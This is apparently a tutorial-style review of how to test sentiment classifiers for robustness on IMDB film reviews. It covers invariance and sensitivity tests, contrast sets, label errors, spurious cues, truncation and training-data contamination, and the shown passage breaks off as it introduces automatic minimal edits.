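# Testing the robustness of sentiment classifiers with perturbed and contrasting IMDB reviews

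## The classification task and the two kinds of robustness test

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding, from a text alone, whether its writer's opinion is favourable or unfavourable. A sentiment classifier is a program that does this by giving each text a label, in the simplest case "positive" or "negative". Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out texts, which come from the same collection as the training texts but are not used in training. Film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) have been a standard collection since 2011, and the better classifiers now label more than 90% of them correctly.

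Such a score doesn't show how the classifier arrives at its answers. Training and test reviews come from the same website and were selected in the same way, so an accidental regularity in the training reviews (say, that horror films get worse reviews) will mostly hold in the test reviews, and a classifier that relies on it can still score well. Robustness testing breaks these regularities on purpose. The tester edits a review, decides the correct label for the edited text, and compares the classifier's answers before and after. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on about 1,700 IMDB reviews and got 80% accuracy on ordinary test reviews. When crowd workers rewrote those test reviews to express the opposite verdict, accuracy fell to 51%, about what random guessing would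 give.

### The IMDB reviews

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced the collection in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. It has 50,000 labelled reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The labels are based on each reviewer's star rating of the film, from 1 to 10. Reviews rated 4 or lower are negative and those rated 7 or higher are positive; Maas and colleagues left out those in between. The file names include the exact rating. For example, according to the release notes, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, "200_8.txt" is a test review with eight stars.

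Because the labels come from star ratings, a review's text can contradict its label, and a tester has to look for such errors before counting anything against a classifier. The dataset also leaves out middling reviews, so if an edit turns a rave into a lukewarm review, there is no correct label to test against. An edit meant to change the label therefore has to turn a clearly positive review into a clearly negative one, or the reverse.

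The collection holds at most 30 reviews of any one film, since reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings, and no film appears in both the training and the test half. Maas and colleagues were worried about overlap like that in an older benchmark of 2,000 film reviews, where 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review. In the standard splits of that benchmark, about half of the test reviews had a training review of the same film with the same label, so a program could do well by memorising character names. Separating the films prevents this, but a program can still rely on words that recur across films, such as the names of genres and busy actors.

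### Four families of classifier

A bag-of-words linear model ignores word order. It gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the review, and picks the label by whether the total is above or below a threshold. The linear support vector machine (SVM) is the usual example, and Maas and colleagues got about 88% accuracy with one. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the review word by word and updates a running state, so word order can affect the result. A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT first learns general patterns of language by filling in missing words in a large body of text, and is then trained on labelled reviews to classify sentiment. A prompted large language model may need no sentiment training. The tester puts the review into an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and takes the label from the reply, so the wording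 of the instruction is part of the classifier. The model may well have been trained on the test reviews, which have been public since 2011.

The older families are not far behind transformers on ordinary accuracy. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.6% for a linear SVM, 85.2% for an LSTM and 93.0% for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The gap is much wider on edited reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT and an SVM on the same 1,700 reviews, BERT led by 7 points on the original test reviews (87.4% against 80.0%) and by 31 points on the rewritten ones (82.2% against 51.0%).

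A limit on input length can spoil a robustness test. Shanto and colleagues limited their encoders' input to 128 tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words. Many reviews are longer, and those of Kaushik and colleagues ran to 329 tokens even after they had dropped the longest fifth. If an edit falls beyond the limit, the classifier never receives it, so its prediction can't change. The classifier will then pass any invariance test and fail any sensitivity test based on that edit, however well it handles language.

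### Invariance and sensitivity

A robust classifier must meet two requirements. In what follows, *x* is the original review, *x′* is the edited one, *f* is the classifier, and *y* is the label a competent reader would give.

- Invariance: if *y(x′) = y(x)*, then *f(x′) = f(x)*. A label-preserving edit should leave the prediction alone.
- Sensitivity: if *y(x′) ≠ y(x)*, then *f(x′) ≠ f(x)*. A label-changing edit should change the prediction.

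Papers use different names for these failures. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a failure of invariance "fickle" and a failure of sensitivity "obstinate". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, name each failure after what the model has too much of, so their "sensitivity-based" examples are failures of invariance and their "invariance-based" examples are failures of sensitivity.

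Sensitivity also has a weaker form. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe CheckList, a general method for testing language software that includes "directional expectation" tests. In one, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines, and counted a failure only if the classifier's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of the cases. Such a test suits edits that push the sentiment one way without reversing it, and it works on unlabelled texts because the tester only compares the classifier's outputs before and after the edit.

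Passing one kind of test means little unless the classifier also passes the other. A classifier that outputs "positive" for every text passes every invariance test, because no edit can change its answer, but it is right on half of the IMDB test set. A different program could store the test reviews with their gold labels, return the stored label for an exact match, and return the opposite label for any edited version of a stored review. This program would be right on every original and pass every test in which the edit reverses the verdict, so it would have perfect contrast consistency (the share of original-and-edit pairs on which a classifier is right both times). But it would fail invariance tests, because even an added comma would change its answer.

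Invariance and sensitivity concern only whether the prediction changes, so a classifier can satisfy either one while mislabeling both the original and the edited review. Suppose it labels a positive review negative. It satisfies invariance if it still outputs "negative" after a typo, and sensitivity if it switches to "positive" after the verdict is reversed, but both outputs are wrong. Chen and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues avoid this problem by starting only from originals that the classifier labels correctly. With two possible labels, both demands then require the classifier to label the edited text correctly.

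Real classifiers are less extreme than the two useless ones, but training can push them in either direction. Chen and colleagues showed this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (they did not test IMDB). They trained RoBERTa on sentences with randomly swapped synonyms. Attacks that search for a damaging set of synonyms then succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 31% after normal training. But the success rate rose from 56% to 67% for attacks that swap one word for its antonym, which succeed if the prediction does not change. Accuracy on unedited sentences fell only from 87.7% to 86.2%, so an ordinary test would barely have revealed these changes. The antonym figures need some caution because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an antonym does not always change the correct label, so some of the "successes" will be correct predictions.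 The conflict is also not inevitable. When they trained against both kinds of edit together, both attacks succeeded less often than after normal training (28% for synonyms, 33% for antonyms).

Tramèr and colleagues, who worked with images of handwritten digits, trace the conflict to the way researchers measure the size of an edit. If a model's prediction stays the same under every edit below a certain size, it also stays the same when a small edit changes the correct label. They call a measure of size "aligned" if every item with the same label as the original is closer to it than any item with a different label. Counting changed words is not aligned, because inserting "not" changes only one word but can reverse a verdict, while a careful paraphrase can change twenty words and preserve it. They also prove that building an aligned measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because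 anyone who had one could label a new item correctly every time by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. So no similarity score can guarantee that an edit has kept the label, and a person has to read the edited review to check.

### One review, edited six ways

The following review is an invention, and the later examples edit it again:

> The plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, but the cast is superb and I would watch it again. 8/10.

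The reviewer complains twice but ends with a favourable verdict. Suppose the star rating, which determines the gold label, is also favourable, so the label is positive. The "8/10" at the end is an in-text rating, which the reviewer typed into the review. The star rating is a separate entry on the website.

| Edit | What changes | Correct label | Demand tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typo | "superb" → "supreb" | positive | invariance |
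| Synonym swap | "superb" → "excellent" | positive | invariance |
| Genre swap | "horror" → "romantic" | positive | invariance |
| In-text rating, same side | "8/10" → "9/10" | positive | invariance |
| In-text rating, other side | "8/10" → "3/10" | disputable | depends on the readers' verdict |
| Reversed verdict | "…drag, the cast is dreadful and I would never watch it again. 3/10." | negative | sensitivity |

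Swapping a word for its synonym can change the meaning of a sentence. A thesaurus lists "throw" as a synonym for "cast", but "the throw is superb" is no longer about actors. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which an automatic swap turns into "the whole competition of human kind".

The reversed verdict follows the three rules that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers: the opposite label must apply, the review must stay coherent, and nothing should change without need. The rating changes along with the prose to keep the review coherent, while the thin plot and the dragging scenes can stay. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call an original together with such close edits a contrast set. They describe adversarial examples, which aim to change the prediction while the label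 stays the same, as "almost the methodological opposite".

Changing only "8/10" to "3/10" makes a review contradict itself. Readers may disagree about whether to trust the prose or the number, so until they have settled the label, the edit can't test whether a classifier keeps its prediction when it should or changes it when it should. Kaushik and colleagues list changed ratings among the common ways workers reversed a review, but in their example the prose changed too, with "worst" becoming "wildest" as 3 stars became 8. Deleting "8/10" altogether is a cleaner way to find out whether a classifier relies on the number. The remaining sentence is still favourable, so the prediction should stay the same.

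### What makes a cue spurious

The table includes the genre swap because genre words are a typical spurious cue, meaning a feature of the text that predicts the label in the data but could be changed without changing the sentiment expressed. This definition is causal. A reviewer writes "superb" because of an opinion about the film, and "horror" because of the film's genre. Both words can correlate with the label, but replacing "superb" with "dreadful" changes the sentiment, while replacing "horror" with another genre does not. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear models trained on IMDB reviews weighted "horror" strongly towards negative and "romantic" strongly towards positive.

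Such a link can arise in two ways, according to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. One is confounding, where a common cause lies behind both the cue and the label: fans of romantic comedies may simply rate all films more generously than fans of horror do. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will look like a sign of quality. (The two mechanisms push in opposite directions here, which is a good reason to measure a cue's direction in the actual data.)

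Veitch and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let *X(z)* be the review as it would have read if the genre had been *z* and all else had stayed the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to genre if *f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))* for any two genres *z* and *z′*. Nobody can observe both versions of a real review. Swapping one word only roughly approximates the missing version, because a review of an actual romance would differ in more places.

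Some words that people call spurious do not fit the definition. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish these features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. For a film title such as "Titanic", both are practically zero. The word "not" is often necessary to the label but seldom sufficient for it. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious, but the two need different tests. Replacing the title should not change the prediction, whereas removing "not" often should, so a change in that case is not a fault in the classifier. In-text ratings are not spurious in the causal sense either, because the number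 is part of the reviewer's verdict, but a classifier that relies on the number alone still ignores the rest of the review.

### The order of work

The tester first checks the gold labels, since a wrong one makes a correct prediction look like a failure. The tester then finds which features predict the label in these reviews, decides whether changing each one should affect the prediction, and edits the reviews accordingly. Readers confirm that each edited review has the label the test assigns to it. They should do this before anyone looks at a classifier's output, so that the results cannot influence which edits are kept. Invariance and sensitivity are then scored separately, because a single average could hide a weakness in one of them. Finally, the tester interprets the results, since a failed test can still result from a faulty edit.

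## Checking the reviews and labels before testing

Each gold label comes from the reviewer's star rating, but a classifier has only the text, which doesn't always reveal the reviewer's opinion. Some reviewers list faults for three paragraphs and still give eight stars because they enjoyed the film. Others retell the plot with little comment. An ironic review can praise a film in every sentence even though the reviewer disliked it.

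*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) includes two IMDB reviews that plainly contradict their labels. One has a positive label, although its writer calls the film a disappointment and the content "pretty horrible". The other has a negative label, although its writer found the film better than expected and would "definitely" recommend it. A classifier that predicts the correct sentiment for these reviews is marked wrong on both.

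### How many IMDB labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test sets for label errors, including the 25,000 IMDB test reviews. Paying people to check everything would have cost too much, so they first used confident learning to pick out likely errors. They trained FastText, a simple word-based classifier, and took each review's predicted probabilities from a version that had not trained on that review. They set each label's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gave that label across the reviews carrying it. A review labelled positive counted as a likely error if its probability of being negative reached the threshold for "negative". They estimated the total number of errors from these counts and flagged that many reviews, starting with those where the classifier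 most strongly favoured the other label.

This produced 1,310 possibly mislabeled reviews. Five crowd workers judged each one, and Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. They counted 725 errors, or 2.9% of the test set. But a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of those reviews. The workers reached no majority on the other 552, which suggests an unclear review (or careless workers) more than a wrong label.

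Chong and colleagues suspected that some workers had been careless, because they had spent unreasonably little time on each text and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. The researchers had the same 1,310 reviews judged again under stricter conditions, with the following results.

| Workers' verdict on the 1,310 suspects | Northcutt and colleagues | Chong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
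| Majority for the original label | 585 | 769 |
| Majority for one other label | 173 | 183 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 |
| Errors as a share of the test set | 2.9% | 2.2% |

Agreement between workers rose from 0.131 to 0.464 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The second set of figures is therefore more trustworthy, though agreement was still modest. Only 105 reviews had a majority for another label both times.

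Both error rates are probably too low, because nobody read the 23,690 reviews that the program had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues had experts check unflagged items in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the experts disputed 16% of those labels. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them easy to confuse, so that figure is weak evidence about a dataset with two labels.

Factories often decide whether to accept a batch of goods by inspecting a random sample and counting the defects. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies this method, called acceptance sampling, to labels. Under the stricter of its two settings, IMDB's known error rate fell between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, where the method can't reliably determine whether to accept the labels. A robustness test usually needs only a few hundred original reviews,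 so reading them all is simpler than sampling.

### Why a language model should not settle the labels

Chong and colleagues found that language models are good at finding reviews that may be mislabeled. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the training reviews, then ranked the test reviews by the probability it gave to the gold label, lowest first. Across their datasets, this ranking found real errors considerably better than earlier methods did. People still decided which labels were wrong, and there is good reason not to leave that decision to a model.

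Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, compared human sentiment labels with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank rather than IMDB. It consists of sentences and fragments from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, each scored for sentiment by at least three people. They removed the shortest texts, which left 150,030. GPT-4o had to label each one positive, negative or neutral, and it matched the human label for 82.6% of the negative texts, 68.0% of the neutral ones and 63.6% of the positive ones.

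Most mismatches involved "neutral". GPT-4o and people gave opposite labels to only 2,735 texts (1.8%), and GPT-4o's label was the negative one in 2,505 of these. Messerschmidt and colleagues studied 457 of the opposite labels and sorted them by apparent cause. In 175 cases, the sentiment depended on something outside the text, such as who the audience was or how good another film had been. For example, GPT-4o labelled "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" positive. The other 282 cases involved the wording, including 72 with contradictory phrases, 46 with comparisons, 30 with sarcasm and 103 that fitted no narrower group. Some of the errors seem to come from confusing a film's subject with its quality. People scored a line about a film's "powerful commentary on how governments lie" as positive, but GPT-4o labelled it negative.

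The two researchers who read the 457 disputed texts sided with GPT-4o on 203 of them (44%). They agreed with about 70% of its "positive" labels but only about 18% of its "negative" ones. Part of that gap comes from how they chose the texts. They kept every text that people had scored as negative and GPT-4o as positive, including many that people had placed just below neutral, but they kept texts with the opposite disagreement only if people had scored them as strongly positive. A full IMDB review also gives far more context than a fragment such as "Going to win any academy awards", so these rates are not a reliable guide to IMDB. The causes of the disagreements probably do apply there, so a tester should read most carefully the reviews that compare the film with another, recommend it only to some viewers, or use irony.

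### What a wrong label does to the score

If 3% of 500 original reviews carry the wrong label, 15 contrast pairs start from a wrong label. The 3% rate is an assumption, close to the total that Northcutt and colleagues found. Counting only their clear reversals, three or four of the 500 reviews would be mislabeled.

Suppose a review has a positive gold label but its text is negative. A correct classifier outputs "negative", and the test marks it wrong. If the editor then reverses the text, it becomes positive, but the expected label is now negative, so the classifier is marked wrong again. If the editor barely changes the text because it is already negative, the classifier gets the edited version right, but the pair still fails on the original. A perfect classifier would therefore have a contrast consistency of 97%.

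If a classifier fails on 6% of the 485 correctly labeled pairs, it has 29 real failures, and the 15 mislabeled pairs bring the total to 44. Label errors then make up about a third of its apparent failures, even though they affect only 3% of all pairs. That share grows as the classifier improves.

Wrong labels affect invariance tests less, because comparing a prediction before and after an edit does not require a gold label. The exception is a test that keeps only the original reviews a classifier labels correctly. Wrong labels then exclude some reviews the classifier got right and include some it got wrong.

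Label errors can also favour one classifier over another. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures whose labels people had corrected. The classifier that scored best on the original, wrong labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the one that scored worst came first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed. They suspect that larger models learn the systematic mistakes in a dataset's labels. The study did not repeat the comparison on IMDB, but a classifier trained on star ratings could in principle learn when ratings don't match the text.

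A tester shouldn't check only the reviews that a classifier gets wrong. Removing the label errors among them raises the classifier's score but leaves in place the label errors that made some of its wrong predictions count as correct.

### Tags, duplicates and length limits

The raw IMDB files contain HTML line-break tags (`<br />`) from the website. These tags take up space in the classifier's input, and a simple word splitter may treat "br" as a word. An editor or a language model that rewrites a review will often omit the tags, which can spoil the comparison because the edited version then differs from the original in formatting as well as in sentiment. Replacing the tags with a space or a line break in both versions fixes these problems. Deleting them would join the last word of one sentence to the first word of the next. A fine-tuned classifier should get text cleaned in the same way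 as its training reviews.

If a test review also appears in the training half, a classifier can get it right from memory, and if it appears twice in the sample, one failure counts as two. Maas and colleagues put different films in the two halves, but this doesn't exclude all duplicates, because a user can post the same text under two titles. To find exact copies, the tester removes tags and extra spaces, converts the text to lowercase and compares the results. Finding near-copies requires a further search for reviews that share long runs of words. A person should check the matches, since two reviewers may quote the same line of dialogue.

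Length limits are easier to overlook. If the limit cuts off the edited words, the classifier gets a false pass on an invariance test because its input hasn't changed. For example, if 150 words of plot summary are added before the review of the superb cast, a classifier limited to 128 tokens doesn't receive any mention of the cast, so it will pass any synonym swap for "superb". In a contrast pair, the cut may fall between two edits, so that the classifier receives only part of the change that reverses the verdict.

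Adding a sentence near the beginning of a review can also push later words past the limit, and the lost words may include the verdict. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing ending rather than the added sentence.

The tester can check for truncation problems by running both versions of a review through the classifier's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with the usual cut-off applied. If the two shortened inputs are identical, the pair is useless as a test and must be dropped. It is safest to use only reviews that fit within the limit both before and after editing, and to state that the results apply to reviews up to that length. The limit is rarely a problem with hosted language models, though the tester's own code may shorten texts before sending them.

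### Reviews that the model may have trained on

The IMDB reviews could have entered a language model's training data in several ways. On the website, each review usually appears next to its star rating. The dataset stores reviews in folders named after their labels, and many websites host copies of it. Kaushik et al. and Gardner et al. also published their contrast pairs with labels. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes a scale of exposure from general information about a benchmark to its items with their labels, and a model's exposure to the IMDB reviews could fall anywhere on it.

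Exposure to the reviews during training can raise some scores and lower others. A model that has memorised an original review and its label may repeat that label for any close variant. It will then pass invariance tests, where the correct label stays the same, and fail sensitivity tests, where the correct label changes. A model that has memorised the published contrast pairs, however, will do well on both reviews in each pair.

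Three studies tested whether language models had memorized IMDB reviews. In the earliest, *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave a model the dataset's name, the split, the label and the opening of a review, and asked it to supply the rest word for word. From ten training and ten test reviews, GPT-4 reproduced at least one training review exactly but no test reviews, and GPT-3.5 reproduced none from either set.

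A model can recognise a text that it cannot reproduce, so the same two researchers, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), devised an easier test in *Data Contamination Quiz*. The models had to pick the original review from a list that also included three versions with some words replaced by synonyms and the option "none of these". The researchers adjusted for the models' bias towards certain positions in the list. On 100 IMDB test reviews, GPT-4 picked the original about 82% of the time, GPT-3.5 between 46% and 55%, and Llama 2 between 4% and 14%. The ranges reflect a correction for guessing. Asking the models to complete the same reviews detected no contamination.

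The 82% may be too high. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, point out that text with swapped synonyms often reads less naturally, so a model can find the original by its fluency. They added an order quiz, in which the model picks which of four reviews comes directly after a given one in the dataset. On IMDB test reviews, Claude 3 scored 65% and LLaMA 3 scored 86%, compared with 25% for guessing, while results on most of the newer benchmarks were close to chance. They conclude that IMDB may have been in the training data of GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 3. But the dataset holds up to 30 reviews of a film, and if neighbouring files discuss the same film, a model can choose the right review in the order quiz by its subject.

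The methods also don't agree with each other. Samuel and colleagues found almost no correlation between the synonym quiz and the order quiz. When they deliberately trained LLaMA 2 on parts of six other benchmarks, none of their five methods tracked how much of that data it had received. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reports that several statistical measures did about as well as chance on Pythia, a small open model. So a negative result from such a check doesn't rule out that a model has trained on the reviews. The IMDB studies also cover only models from 2023 and 2024. It is sensible to assume that a current model has trained on the reviews, probably with their labels.

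A model can't have memorised a newly edited review that did not exist when it was trained, but most of the original text remains, along with any associations the model has learned from it. Contamination is also harder to detect in edited reviews. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most detection methods look for complete, unaltered test sets and are poor at finding partial or noisy copies.

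Editing a review also doesn't remove what a model already knows about the film. A model that knows a film's reputation could lean towards "positive" for a classic, even when the review attacks it. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) reports that three recent models, given only a film's title and year, answered 39% to 41% of multiple-choice questions about it correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers then dropped questions until the models scored no better than chance without the film. A tester of sentiment classifiers can run a similar check by asking for the likely verdict from the title alone.

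Testers can also score the model on published and newly written edits of the same originals. A much higher score on the published edits suggests that the model saw them in training, unless the new edits are harder. Testers can also add a small set of reviews posted after the model's training data ends, labelled by the same rule. New edits should stay unpublished until testing is over. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) includes contamination after a model's release, and some providers may train later models on what users send them.

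### Choosing the originals

The tester can now draw the sample, for instance to end up with 500 originals.

1. Start from the test half. Clean the tags, remove duplicates, and set aside reviews that are too long for any of the classifiers. Taking one review per film avoids counting the same cast and plot several times.
2. Divide the reviews by gold label, and divide each half into three length bands of equal size. Draw 100 at random from each of the six groups. This gives 600 reviews, which allows for losses, and prevents short reviews from crowding out the long ones, where mixed verdicts are likelier.
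3. Hide the file names, which contain the star rating, and shuffle the reviews. Two readers separately mark each writer's overall verdict as positive, negative, mixed or impossible to tell. They read the text as the classifier will receive it, including any in-text rating.
4. Apply a rule fixed in advance, such as the one below.

| The two readers | Star-rating label | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
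| Both positive or both negative | Same | Keep |
| Both positive or both negative | Opposite | Correct the label and mark the review as corrected |
| Any other combination | Either | Leave out and list separately |

This follows Northcutt and colleagues, who corrected a label when people agreed on a better one and removed the item when they did not agree. A third reader could settle some of the disagreements, but after a two-to-one vote a reasonable person would still dispute the original review's label, and the labels of all its edited versions would be open to the same dispute.

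Leaving reviews out makes the remaining set clearer than IMDB reviews in general, so classifiers will probably do better on it. The tester should therefore report how many reviews were removed from each of the six groups. If most of them were long negative reviews, the final scores give little evidence of how well classifiers handle such reviews.

The last step is to save the list of original reviews before running any classifier. Northcutt and colleagues warn that IMDB has no overall index, which makes it hard to match reviews between computers. The list should therefore give each review's folder, file name and text, not just its position in a loaded dataset.

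## Finding cues the classifier should not depend on

After choosing the original reviews, the tester has to decide what to edit in them. Corpus statistics can show that a word predicts the label in the training reviews, but not that a particular classifier uses it. The tester therefore uses quick methods like these to find candidate cues, then tests each cue by editing it and running the classifier again.

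### Counting words

The simplest method is to take each word in the vocabulary and count how the reviews containing it divide between the two labels. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turn this count into a z-statistic, which measures how far the division is from what chance would produce. (Matt Gardner also led the 2020 paper that introduced contrast sets.)

*z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)*

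Here *n* is the number of reviews that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of those reviews that have the given label, and *p₀* is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so *p₀* is 0.5.

Suppose "zombie" appears in 400 training reviews, 240 of them negative. Then *p̂* is 0.6, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and *z* is 0.1/0.025 = 4.0. Chance produces a value that high about three times in 100,000, so this would be strong evidence if the tester had chosen "zombie" in advance. But a tester who checks every word in a vocabulary of 28,000 should expect about one to score that high by chance.

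Gardner and colleagues handle this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. They used a level of 0.01 and 28,000 words, which puts the cut-off at a *z* of about 5. To reach it, a word found in 400 reviews must have at least 250 negative ones, so "zombie" falls just short. A word in 10,000 reviews reaches the cut-off if 52.5% of them are negative, while a word in 25 reviews reaches it only if all 25 are.

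Earlier studies often ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a label's share among the reviews containing a word with its share overall. With balanced labels, this ranks words by *p̂* alone, so a word that occurs in a single review comes out on top. The z-statistic also accounts for frequency, so it picks up common words that slightly favor one label. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, "for" and "to" had the highest *z* for one label. Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words affect a classifier by giving single words to ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. Words with the highest *z* for a label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 points compared with words that had the lowest. A single word is a very unnatural input, as they acknowledge, so the effect in whole sentences could differ.

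Gardner and colleagues counted every occurrence of a word separately. This matters little in one-sentence texts, but a film review can contain "zombie" nine times, so for IMDB it is better to count the reviews that contain the word. Reviews of the same film also tend to agree, so a character's name can get a high *z* from two or three films, and the tester should note how many films a word comes from. A high *z* doesn't mean a strong association, because *z* also grows with the number of reviews. If 60% of 4,000 reviews were negative instead of 60% of 400, *z* would be 12.6, although the word would be no better as a predictor.

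Most words at the top of the list will be ordinary sentiment words such as "worst" and "superb". The tester has to remove these by hand, leaving genres, names, numbers and traces of formatting. Ratings are easy to miss because a tokenizer may split "8/10" into "8", "/" and "10", and "10" also appears in "2/10". Treating each rating as one token avoids this.

A low *z* doesn't mean that a word is irrelevant to sentiment either. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy grammar. Half of the positive sentences call something "great" and half say it "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative sentences call it "disappointing" and half say it "isn't great". Each of these words appears equally often under both labels, so its *z* is zero, yet changing any one of them reverses the sentiment. Real reviews are never so evenly balanced, but counting single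 words still misses cues that work only in combination.

### Weights in a linear model

A linear classifier fits all its word weights together, so each weight reflects what that word adds to the others. If reviews of zombie films often contain "awful", then "awful" gets most of the negative weight, and "zombie" gets only the remainder.

The linear models of Kaushik and colleagues gave large weights to "romantic" and "horror", and also to less obvious words. "Will", "my", "both", "lives" and "especially" counted as positive, and "jesus", "own", "even", "instead", "minutes" and "script" as negative. Some of these may be parts of real complaints, such as "not even funny" or "instead of a plot". With only 1,707 training reviews and thousands of words, some weights will also be due to chance, and the weight for "jesus" looks like one of them. The tester can train the model on several random halves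 of the data and drop any word whose weight changes sign.

Crowd workers had reversed the verdict of each training review by changing only what they had to. Kaushik and colleagues also measured how well the unchanged text predicts a review's label. They deleted the changed passages from the original reviews, trained classifiers on what remained, and tested them on intact reviews. The SVM got 57.8%, naive Bayes (another classifier that works from word counts) got 59.1% and an LSTM got 60.2%. With 488 test reviews, even the SVM's accuracy is 3.4 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

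They note that the remaining text was compatible with either verdict, so its link with the label looks spurious. That is probably only part of the explanation. Two workers given the same review mostly changed different passages, so the text one left alone will often include sentiment the other would have edited. A worker can also turn praise into sarcasm by adding a few words, without changing the praise itself. Two other classifiers, BERT and an LSTM using pre-trained ELMo word representations, scored 49.2% and 50.3%, no better than guessing. They may have failed to learn such weak cues from so few reviews, or reviews with text removed may be poor training material for models that use context.

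The main weakness of linear weights as a guide is that they describe the linear model, and a transformer trained on the same reviews may depend on different cues.

### Attribution methods

Attribution methods examine a trained classifier directly. Feature attribution scores each word in a review by its influence on the prediction, usually by calculating how much a small change to the model's numerical representation of that word would change the output. Instance attribution retrieves the training reviews that most influenced a prediction. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combines the two by highlighting the influential words within influential training reviews.

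They tested these methods on a known cue, the in-text rating. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews, used 2,000 for validation, and chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating. Then they counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring words. This happened for 64% and 78% of the reviews with two kinds of feature attribution, and for 48% to 99% with the combined methods, depending on the variant. Retrieving influential training reviews without highlighting any words in them never identified a number.

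An unknown cue is much harder to find. In a second experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artificial cues in IMDB reviews, for instance by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into the positive training reviews. Nine graduate students in the field tried to identify the cues from reviews that the model had misclassified. They identified 4% of the cues when shown influential training reviews, 32% when shown highlighted words in the misclassified review, and 47% with the combined method.

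Going through highlights one review at a time is slow. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) grouped reviews automatically by their highlighted words. They took 2,500 test reviews that BERT had labelled negative, kept the five highest-scoring words of each, and sorted the reviews into five clusters by those words. Four clusters were full of words like "terrible" and "boring". The top terms of the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

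A search for typical rating patterns found 245 reviews with a numeric rating among the 2,500. The cluster contained half of them, and 98% of its members had a rating. Most of the rated reviews it missed had at most one digit among their five top words, which suggests that BERT doesn't always give the number much weight. Grouping the reviews by PMI failed to isolate the ratings, because a "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews.

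An attribution method that works well in one study can do poorly in another. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which sums the effect of small changes along a path from a blank input to the full review, was better than plain gradients at putting ratings in the top five, but Ebert and colleagues found it poor at producing the cluster. Ebert and colleagues' clusters also ignore word order, so they can't show whether the classifier depends on a review's length or a word's position. And a high score for "not" doesn't show whether the classifier considered the rest of the sentence.

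### Automatic minimal edits

Another approach is to have a program search for a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction, then examine the edit. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) introduced such a program, MiCE, in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* and applied it to a RoBERTa classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB.

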